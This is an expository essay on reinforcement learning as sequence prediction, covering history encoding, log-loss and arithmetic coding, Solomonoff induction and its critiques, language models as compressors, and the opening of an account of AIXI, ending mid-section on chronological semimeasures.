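# Agents as sequence predictors: the theory, its assumptions and the cost of discrete encodings

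## How an agent's interaction becomes a string of symbols

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, from a chess program to a thermostat, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. The two take turns sending each other signals, and a complete record of the exchange is one long string of symbols, like a line of text. This suggests that choosing actions can be reduced to predicting strings. A system that can predict how such strings continue can work out what would probably follow each available action, then choose well by comparing those predictions.

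Ray Solomonoff described a universal predictor for strings in 1964, and from 2000 on Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with such a predictor. Trained sequence models that output actions symbol by symbol also reduce acting to predicting a sequence, but with far weaker guarantees. In every version, someone first has to decide what counts as a symbol and what order the symbols come in.

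### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$, and the environment answers with a percept $e_t$. The percept is a pair $(o_t, r_t)$: an observation, and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Then step $t+1$ begins. Actions come from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ and percepts from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$, and each of these sets is an alphabet. The record after $t$ steps is the history:

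$$h_{1:t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$$

The shorthand $h_{<t}$ stands for everything before step $t$. Kim and Lee (2026) use this notation in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, and most of the literature that follows Hutter uses similar notation.

Two rules generate the string. A policy $\pi$ gives each possible next action a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, and an environment $\nu$ gives each possible next percept a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Both may draw on the entire past. Neither may draw on the future: an action has no effect on percepts that came before it, a constraint that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, build into their definition of an environment under Hutter's name for it, the chronological condition. When a policy meets an environment, the probability of a whole history is a product with one factor for each symbol:

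$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\,\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

For example, an agent that controls a room heater can switch it on (1) or off (0), so an action takes one bit. A sensor covers 0 to 40 °C and reports one of eight bins, each 5 °C wide, which takes three bits, from 000 for 0 to 5 °C up to 111 for 35 to 40 °C. The occupant likes the room between 20 and 25 °C, so the reward bit is 1 when the reading falls in that bin and 0 otherwise. Each step therefore takes five bits, written here in the order action, reading, reward. If the agent turns the heater on and the room warms to 21 °C, the step is 11001. If it then turns the heater off and the room cools to 19 °C, the next step is 00110, and the whole interaction becomes the string 1100100110.

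| Step | Action | Temperature | Observation | Reward | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on (1) | 21 °C | 100 | 1 | 11001 |
| 2 | off (0) | 19 °C | 011 | 0 | 00110 |

The history is the string 1100100110, with no separators. Anyone who knows the five-bit layout can split it back into its parts, but a predictor that works bit by bit has to learn the layout. Veness and colleagues noted this drawback in one version of their own agent. Their test problems used the same kind of code, ranging from 3 bits per step in a one-dimensional maze to 26 in a version of Pac-Man.

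### Predicting the next symbol

To predict a string $x_1 x_2 x_3 \dots$ means to state, before each symbol arrives, a probability for every symbol that could come. A single best guess isn't enough. The chain rule of probability ties these one-step predictions to the probability of the whole string:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A next-symbol predictor and a probability distribution over whole strings are equivalent. Multiplying the predictor's one-step probabilities gives a string's probability, and dividing $P(x_{1:t})$ by $P(x_{<t})$ gives the predicted probability of $x_t$.

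The usual score for a predictor is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is zero if the predictor assigned that symbol probability 1, one bit for probability 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and infinite for probability 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a string is $-\log_2 P(x_{1:n})$, which is also the length of an ideal code for that string.

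Log-loss rewards honest probabilities. If the symbols really come from a distribution $P$ and the predictor uses $Q$, the expected extra loss from using $Q$ instead of $P$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_{x} P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and this is never negative, as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, recalls among his preliminaries. No predictor can beat the true distribution on average.

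For a history the total splits into two parts:

$$-\log_2 \nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \sum_{i} -\log_2 \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i}) \;+\; \sum_{i} -\log_2 \nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

The heater's ten bits consist of eight percept bits and two action bits. A predictor with no information about the heater gives each percept bit probability 1/2, so its total log loss is 8 bits. A better predictor has learned that the reward bit follows from the reading, and it gives the correct bin probability 1/2 each time. Its total loss is 2 bits. Predicting the agent as well adds the loss on the two action bits, which is 2 more bits if the agent tosses a fair coin.

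Whether to score the actions depends on the purpose. Behaviour cloning, which learns a policy from recorded demonstrations, means making the first sum small. Learning how the world responds, the subject of Hutter's theory, means making the second sum small while taking the actions as given. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, warns that an environment predicts percepts given the actions, which are inputs, and is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. The double bar in $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ marks the actions as inputs. The string looks the same either way, so it's easy to miss that half of its symbols may not be predicted.

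The theory also measures how simple a candidate environment is, using the length of a computer program. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unbounded tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if it receives the right program, which is a string of bits, and the program's length is the number of bits. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print a million coin flips. The choice of universal machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, though Leike points out that the constant can be large. The environment can also be a Turing machine. In the account of AIXI in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), this machine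 reads the agent's actions from a one-way input tape and writes observations and rewards on a one-way output tape.

Program length and log-loss are both measured in bits, so they are easy to combine. The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) includes an agent that adds them. It looks for the environment model that minimizes the length of the model's shortest program plus its weighted log-loss on the percepts so far, then acts as if that model were true.

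### Reward, discounting and value

An agent that only cared about the next reward would make a poor heater controller, since warming a cold room takes several steps. The theory instead asks the agent to maximise a sum of future rewards, and because an endless sum may diverge, later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, Kim and Lee define the return as

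$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the room is comfortable from the third step onward, the return at the first step is $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

The value of a policy is its expected return given the history so far, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}[R_t \mid h_{<t}]$, and an optimal policy is one that reaches the highest possible value. Value also has a recursive form, the Bellman equation:

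$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[(1-\gamma) r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{1:t})\big]$$

Every term on the right-hand side is either a reward the agent could read off the string or a probability of how the string continues. An agent with a good enough predictor of percepts, and enough computation, can therefore estimate the value of a given policy.

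Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent must predict. Rewards from step $H$ onward can contribute at most $\gamma^H$ to the return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that bound falls below 0.01 at 44 steps, so a controller that acts once a minute has an effective horizon of about three-quarters of an hour. If it acts every ten seconds with the same $\gamma$, the horizon shrinks to a little over seven minutes. Veness and colleagues sum undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of future steps, but the time those steps cover also depends on the length of each step.

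### Choices the string already contains

The ten heater bits look innocent. They settle several questions before any learning starts.

The encoding assumes that time comes in steps. Leike concedes that dividing a robot's interaction with the world this way may look unnatural, because the world changes continuously, and answers that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway. That is right about the hardware, but it doesn't determine how long a step should be. A heater agent that takes one reading an hour could overheat the room and let it cool again between readings, and the string would contain no record of it.

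The alphabets are finite as well. Leike's practical argument is that an agent takes in and gives out only a finite amount of information per step. His technical argument is that with finite alphabets only finitely many deterministic policies differ in their first $t$ steps. The heater has 512 such policies for two steps, because it has two choices of first action and then a choice of on or off for each of the eight readings that could follow. Finite alphabets, bounded rewards and a summable discount together guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Aslanides allows countably infinite alphabets, and reports that many of the important results, though not all, extend to continuous ones. In the heater example, temperature is continuous, so the designer chooses the eight bins, and the encoding loses any differences within a bin.

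The encoding also assumes that the agent and environment strictly alternate. Aslanides and colleagues describe the interaction as a two-player game in which the players take turns, and in such a game nothing changes while a player decides on a move. But a room keeps cooling while its controller computes, and the string doesn't record how long the agent took. Who moves first is only a convention (in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), histories begin with a percept), but it's less obvious that the interaction should go on forever. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes this for simplicity and sets aside the case where the agent or the environment stops responding.

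Finally, the reward arrives as a symbol inside the percept. The theory doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The heater's reward bit might come from a rule about temperature or from a button that the occupant presses, and the string would look the same. The code must also be able to represent every reward. In one of the test problems of Veness and colleagues, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and rewards range from −100 for opening the tiger's door to 10 for finding the gold. They shifted all rewards upward until none was negative and wrote each as a 7-bit whole number. Aslanides and colleagues take a more general approach, in which the agent maximises a utility function of the whole history and the received reward is a special case.

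### When the latest observation is enough

Much of reinforcement learning makes a further assumption that the history-based theory drops. An environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the latest observation and the current action carry everything the past has to offer about the next percept:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t)$$

In an MDP the observation deserves the name "state", and the agent can forget the rest of the string.

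The heater fails this test. Suppose the latest reading is 100, meaning between 20 and 25 °C, and the agent now sets the heater to off. If the heater has been on for an hour, the radiator is still hot and the next reading may well be 101. If it has been off for an hour, 011 is more likely. The latest observation and the action are the same in both cases, which differ only in their earlier history.

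Some environments fall between the two extremes because a fixed number of recent steps is enough. Veness and colleagues call these environments $n$-Markov. According to Leike, many Atari games become MDPs once the last four frames count as a single observation. The partially observable Markov decision process is another intermediate case, in which a hidden state obeys the Markov condition and the agent sees only percepts that depend on it. If the hidden state can take infinitely many values, this form covers every environment, because the entire history can serve as the state.

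That trick is general, but it removes the repeated visits to each state that typical MDP algorithms learn from. A history never repeats, because it gets longer at every step. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) makes the same point about agents that go on learning after release. With two actions and eight readings per step, ten steps with the heater allow about a trillion different histories. An agent that keeps whole histories therefore needs some way to treat a new one as similar to old ones, whether by compressing it into a short summary or by starting with assumptions about which environments are likely. MDPs remain popular because they are simple enough for practical algorithms and still cover a wide range of problems.

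In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) consider four foundations of reinforcement learning to be at odds with continual learning: the MDP, the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure of success, and benchmarks that come in separate episodes. Hutter's framework drops the MDP but keeps the optimal policy and the expected sum of rewards, and its definition of a good agent depends on both.

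## Universal prediction and its link to compression

Because histories never repeat, a predictor needs some starting assumptions about which strings are likely. Solomonoff's predictor assumes only that some computer program, possibly with coin flips as extra input, generates the string. We leave actions out for now, so the predictor has no influence on the string. We start with data compression because Solomonoff's guarantee follows from a fact about code lengths.

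### From probabilities to codes and back

A code replaces each message with a string of bits. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a receiver can split a stream of codewords without any separators, and the code is a prefix code. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the limits of such codes from intervals. A codeword of length $\ell$ claims all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that codeword, which is an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$. In a prefix code these intervals can't overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1:

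$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

This is Kraft's inequality, and any list of lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix code. A shorter codeword takes up more of the interval and leaves less for the others. The average length is smallest when each message $x$, with probability $p(x)$, gets $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses, with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. A fixed-length code takes three bits to name the winner, while codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits take two on average.

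The horses' chances are all powers of 1/2, so their ideal codeword lengths are whole numbers of bits. A symbol with probability 0.9 has an ideal length of about 0.15 bits, but a code that handles symbols one at a time must use at least one bit for it. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the whole string as a single number.

A predictor might assign weights to three possible sources of a string of bits: 1/2 to one that prints zeros forever, 1/4 to one that alternates 0101…, and 1/4 to one that tosses a fair coin. The probability it gives a string is the weighted sum of the string's probabilities under each source. For the string 0101, the all-zeros source contributes 0, the alternating source contributes $\tfrac14 \cdot 1$, and the coin contributes $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac1{16}$, for a total of 17/64.

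The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Before each symbol, it splits the current interval in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, with the part for 0 below the part for 1. It then keeps the part for the symbol that occurs.

| Symbol | Probability given to it | Log-loss in bits | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 0 to 0.875 |
| 1 | 5/14 | 1.49 | 0.5625 to 0.875 |
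| 0 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.5625 to 0.84375 |
| 1 | 17/18 | 0.08 | 0.578125 to 0.84375 |

The last interval has width 17/64, the probability of the string, and the losses add up to about 1.9 bits. The encoder needs enough bits to specify a number inside that interval. It can use the three bits 101 instead of the original four, because every number whose binary expansion begins with 0.101 lies between 0.625 and 0.75, which is inside the interval. A decoder that has the same predictor and knows that four symbols are coming can recover the string by retracing the splits. For example, 0.625 is below 0.875, so the first symbol is 0.

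Rounding up to whole bits adds less than two bits in total, however long the string is. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the extra length due to limited numerical precision is negligible for ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. A predictor's total log-loss is therefore close to the length of a file that an encoder could produce. Training a language model to minimize log-loss thus also trains it to compress, even if nobody runs an encoder. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that one can calculate the compression rate directly from a model's loss.

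A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If it encodes $x$ in $\ell(x)$ bits, we can assign $x$ the probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$. The probability of symbol $a$ after $x_{<t}$ is then $2^{\ell(x_{<t}) - \ell(x_{<t}a)}$, up to a normalising factor, so symbols that lengthen the file less are more likely. Delétang and colleagues turned gzip, a common file compressor, into a predictor this way and had it complete the right halves of photographs row by row. The results were much noisier than a language model's. One reason they give is that gzip saves space by recognising chunks of several bytes, and a predictor that looks one byte ahead misses most of that benefit. They also warn that good compression doesn't guarantee good samples, because small errors accumulate when a predictor's own output becomes its next input.

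### Mixing every computable source

The three-source predictor is a small Bayesian mixture. For any list of sources $\nu$ with positive weights $w_\nu$ that sum to at most 1, the mixture is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

Its predictions adapt as symbols arrive. After 0101, the alternating source has 16/17 of the remaining weight and the coin has 1/17, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is $\tfrac{16}{17} + \tfrac{1}{17}\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{33}{34}$.

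Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

This property is called dominance, and nearly everything else in the theory follows from it. It means that the mixture's log-loss on a string exceeds that of source $\nu$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$ bits. For the alternating source the excess is at most two bits, and the mixture loses less than two bits in total even if the string alternates for a million symbols.

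Dominance only helps with sources on the list. Suppose the string is 00110011…. By the third symbol, every source on the list except the fair coin has been ruled out, so from then on the mixture loses one bit per symbol, even though the pattern is simple. The obvious fix is a longer list, and Solomonoff proposed including every computable source.

The theory uses program length to weight such a list. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source $\nu$. The programs form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ sum to at most 1, as required for a mixture.

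No program can list exactly those programs that produce output forever, because separating them from the ones that get stuck would require solving the halting problem. Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's proposal a rigorous form around 1970, included the stuck programs in the list. Such a program might print 0101 and then compute forever without printing anything more. It gives 0101 probability 1, but 01010 and 01011 each get probability 0. A semimeasure is an assignment of this kind, in which the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string itself.

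The sources on Levin's list are also computable only in a weaker sense. A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces better and better approximations to it from below. The approximations rise to the true value, but nobody can tell from them how far there is still to go. Unlike the fully computable sources, all lower-semicomputable semimeasures fit on a list that a program can generate. The universal mixture is their weighted sum,

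$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x),$$

and it is itself a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on its own list.

A second construction gives essentially the same object. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe it as feeding random bits to a universal machine. The probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

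where the sum runs over programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$. A string with a short program gets a high probability, since a run of coin flips is more likely to hit on a short program than on a long one.

### The bound on prediction errors

If the symbols come from a computable distribution $\mu$, Solomonoff's result bounds the total error of the universal mixture over the infinite string. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* contains the main steps of the proof, which are short.

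Dominance gives $\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi_U(x_{1:n})} \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$ for every string. Averaging over strings from $\mu$ turns the left side into a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the bound still holds:

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi_U) \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} = K(\mu)\ln 2$$

By the chain rule, this divergence between whole strings is the sum over $t$ of the expected divergences $d_t$ between the two predictions for symbol $t$. Pinsker's inequality then converts divergence into squared error. For a binary symbol it reads

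$$2\,\big(\mu(1\mid x_{<t}) - \xi_U(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le d_t$$

Summing over all steps and dividing by 2 gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\mu(1\mid x_{<t}) - \xi_U(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

If the weights are exactly $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the bound has no additional constant. Other versions of the mixture, such as $M$, have weights that differ by a bounded factor, which adds a constant to the right-hand side. Grau-Moya and colleagues state the bound as $K(\mu)\ln 2$ because they add the squared errors for both symbols. The argument also holds for semimeasures, because the missing probability can only make $d_t$ larger.

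Because the infinite sum of expected squared errors has a finite bound, the errors must approach zero. In the three-source example, when the alternating source is the true one, the bound is $\tfrac12\ln 4 \approx 0.69$ and the actual total is about 0.44, nearly all of it from the second symbol. If the true source has a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 at no more than about 3,500 steps.

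For a source without randomness, the universal predictor makes at most $K(\mu)$ mistakes, where a mistake means giving the true next symbol a probability of at most 1/2. This is because each mistake adds at least one bit of log-loss, and dominance caps the total loss at $K(\mu)$ bits. But the bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. The predictor may be right for a billion symbols and then make another mistake, if the source is a program that changes its behaviour at that point. With random sources, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of additional mistakes the universal predictor makes grows only like the square root of the number made by the predictor that knows $\mu$.

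### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumes that $\mu$ is on the list. This assumption, called realizability, here means that the data come from a computable source. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical assessment of the approach, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it general but still an assumption. Treating it as no restriction requires believing that nature produces only computable sequences, a claim he finds hard to evaluate.

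Dominance partly avoids this problem because it holds for every string, whatever produced it. The universal predictor never loses more than a fixed number of bits to any computable predictor. If the world isn't computable, the universal predictor may predict badly, but no algorithm anyone could run would do much better. Sterkenburg takes this version of the argument seriously, and it seems the better one because it compares methods instead of making a claim about nature.

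The universal predictor in this comparison, however, can't be computed. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can be universal, so the problem isn't specific to Solomonoff's construction. The proof is short in Sterkenburg's setting. Given any computable predictor, we can build a string by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. The string is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor's loss is at least one bit on every symbol.

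Lower semicomputability doesn't make the predictions computable either. A prediction is a ratio, $\xi_U(x_{<t}a)/\xi_U(x_{<t})$, and both numbers are approximated from below. Increases in the numerator raise the ratio, while increases in the denominator lower it. The approximate prediction eventually converges, but it can move up and down along the way, and an observer can't tell whether the latest value is more accurate than the one before. Anyone who needs a prediction therefore has to stop the computation at some point. If a computable rule is used to choose that point, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

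The choice of universal machine can change $K$ by up to a constant $c$, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This constant hardly matters on an infinite string, but it may matter a great deal on the strings people actually have. For example, if $c$ is 1,000 bits, the bound on total squared error can shift by about 347. It's also easy to build a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints any chosen computable sequence. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two such machines give a particular string can be anything. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, limit the ratio between the weights two machines give the same source to $4^{c}$, which is too large to be useful when $c = 1{,}000$. A predictor recovers from a bad choice of machine as data come in, but an agent may not, as the later discussion of optimality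 results explains.

### Induction and Occam's razor

The problem of induction is how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past. The usual Bayesian answer is that this expectation can't be justified unconditionally, because it depends on the prior probabilities one starts with. But Li and Vitányi, whose textbook is the standard work on Kolmogorov complexity, wrote that Solomonoff's universal prior "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution", and Grau-Moya and colleagues say that Solomonoff induction has arguably solved the problem. They argue that it keeps every computable hypothesis, prefers the simple ones, updates by Bayes' rule and provably converges.

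Sterkenburg thinks the case fails, mainly for Putnam's reason. A universal method of prediction should succeed wherever any method can, and it should itself be a method, but no computable predictor meets both demands. Widening the class of methods doesn't help, because the diagonal argument applies again at each higher level of incomputability. Sterkenburg thinks it is as fair to say that Solomonoff's construction meets neither demand as to call it the best compromise between them. If computability no longer matters, he sees little reason to prefer semimeasures to a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions, which is easier to interpret.

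His more surprising argument concerns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. $M$ seems to have this preference built in because it gives short programs more weight, but the link between probability and program length depends on how one chooses to describe the predictor. If the fair coin that feeds the machine is replaced with one that lands heads nine times out of ten, a program's weight depends on how many heads it contains as well as on its length. Yet the resulting predictor is also a fair-coin predictor for some other universal machine. The fair coin and any other suitable computable input distribution generate the same class of universal predictors. These predictors converge because of dominance, which requires only positive weights.

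Grau-Moya and colleagues prove nearly the same theorem, which let them sample programs from a non-uniform distribution without losing universality. Sampling this way raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

The error bound gives Occam's razor some support. Weights that sum to at most 1 must be tiny for almost all of infinitely many hypotheses, and the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are never worse than any other computable weighting by more than a constant factor. In this sense, simplicity weights are the best available. But the constant grows with the length of the program for the rival weighting, which depends on the universal machine. Someone who already suspects what the data are like can pick a weighting, or a machine, that does far better on them. The theorem still holds, but it does little to justify the razor, because it guarantees few errors if the source has a short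 program on your machine and gives no reason to expect that it does.

Solomonoff proposed a more modest role for the theory, as a "gold standard" that practical systems approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of machine and cut-offs, so the advice to approximate rules nothing out. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Supporters answer the worry about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and the worry about the choice of machine by pointing to convergence in the limit. But the approximations lack the convergence guarantee, so supporters can't combine the two answers.

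### Trained networks as compressors

Delétang and colleagues ran the first large test of language models as general compressors. They cut one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes, then compressed the pieces with arithmetic coding, using probabilities from several Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The largest was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gzip and LZMA2, two general-purpose compressors, were run on the uncut data.

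| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG (58.5%) and speech better than FLAC (30.3%), two formats designed for those types of data. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures than its table does (43.4% and 16.4%), but the ranking is the same. The small Transformer, trained on a tenth of the same Wikipedia file, more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

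The last column is the one comparable with Solomonoff's theory. In the dominance bound, the universal mixture's code length is at most a source's log-loss plus the length of that source's program. A decoder needs Chinchilla in order to use its probabilities, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the data being compressed. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models of this kind would have to compress terabytes of data before the savings outweighed the model's size. They also mention a method in which the decoder repeats the training as it decodes, so that only the length of the training script is added to that of the compressed data. This gives large networks a much better score, but it required too much computation to try on theirs.

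They also varied the symbols. Language models usually read tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, instead of single characters. Converting text to tokens loses no information. It leaves fewer symbols to predict but makes each one harder to predict, and in theory these effects should cancel. In practice, the choice of symbols affected compression, and the better choice differed between small and large networks. A network with 38 million parameters compressed text to 6.4% of its original size with single characters and to 9.0% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, while a network with 200,000 parameters did better with the larger vocabulary (19.3% against 22.9%).

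Good compression of photographs and speech is suggestive, but it doesn't make a network a universal predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks directly for universal prediction. Their method repeatedly draws a source at random according to some weights, draws a string from that source, and trains a network on the string by log-loss. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture of the sources with those weights. A perfect network trained this way on the three sources above would assign probability 33/34 to a 0 after 0101. Their own sources were random programs, each limited to 1,000 steps of computation and 256 symbols of output.

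On a simpler family of sources, their largest Transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor, context tree weighting, which a later section explains. On the random programs, every network's loss was below an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, though they call that bound rather loose. Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On strings of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, did better. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes this failure to how those Transformers encoded positions, citing later work by Genewein and colleagues. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's predictor is.

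Opinion has since split. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also reports Wan and Mei's 2025 finding that language models improve more when fine-tuned on examples they had predicted badly than on those they had predicted well, as one would expect of a Bayesian mixture. This is weak evidence, since almost any method that learns from its errors would show the same pattern. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that minimising log-loss doesn't by itself introduce a mixture over programs. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, the program-like structure came from the people who chose the training data, and the network was ordinary. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) likewise finds no general equivalence between the two systems. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), however,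 links Transformer weights to programs on a Turing machine and derives description-length bounds that hold in the limit, but these bounds don't establish whether ordinary training finds the right weights.

Li and Teng analyze a network that approximates the mixture without matching it exactly. If the network's expected log-loss on strings drawn from the mixture is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, its total squared error, averaged over sources according to their weights, is at most $\eta\ln 2$ higher than the mixture's. For a single source $\mu$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w_\mu$, which is $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$ for the universal mixture.

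In Li and Teng's construction, the network predicts perfectly except after one opening, which has probability $q$ under the mixture. After that opening, it gives both symbols probability 1/2 for the next $N$ steps. This adds at most $qN$ bits to the log-loss on average, which is small because the opening is rare. With $q = 2^{-20}$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the network can predict at chance for more than 10,000 symbols and still have almost perfect log-loss. Li and Teng drafted their proofs with AI tools and report that they checked all of them, and this one is easy to verify by hand.

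They also show that a designer can protect a rare family of sources by giving it a fixed share $\lambda$ of the training data. The penalty then depends on $\eta/\lambda$ and no longer on how rare the family was. But this requires the designer to know in advance which rare histories matter, and an agent's own actions can lead it into histories that rarely occurred in training.

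## From prediction to choice: AIXI

A forecast alone doesn't determine what to do. Someone who knows that the chance of rain is 20% still has to weigh the nuisance of carrying an umbrella against that of getting wet. If carrying it is equally annoying in any weather and getting wet is ten times as bad, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%.

This decision is easy because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Hutter (2003) writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it". When actions don't affect future symbols, a predictor and a table of losses are enough, and the best policy is greedy, meaning it minimises the expected loss of the current step and ignores later ones. The heater agent can't work this way because switching the heater on changes the next reading and many after it.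 It has to compare the consequences of "on" and "off" several steps ahead.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) concludes that active systems can't be reduced to induction. His agent, AIXI, uses a universal predictor to predict how the environment responds, which is the only thing the agent doesn't know. The rest is classical decision theory, in which the agent searches through possible futures to maximise reward.

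The reward also determines which side is the agent. In Hutter's model the agent and the environment are both Turing machines, and each reads the tape that the other writes. Without rewards, the two labels would be interchangeable. Hutter gives the reward to only one side because people will be part of the agent's environment and want to dictate what counts as good. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the agent can learn the rule that generates them like any other feature of the environment.

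### Why actions get no probability

Hutter's theory represents an environment as a chronological semimeasure. This is a function $\nu$ that gives each percept string a number between 0 and 1, for each string of actions, and that satisfies

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1} \parallel a_{1:t+1})$$

for every history and every next action $a_{t+1}$. The condition appears in this form in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The next action occurs only on the right-hand side, so the probability of the percepts so far can't depend on it. If the environment is certain to send another percept, the two sides are equal. The inequality leaves room for programs that get stuck.

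The sum runs over percepts, not actions, because actions are inputs. In the heater example, the probabilities of the eight possible readings after "on" add up to at most 1, and so do those of the eight readings after "off", so all sixteen together can add up to as much as 2.

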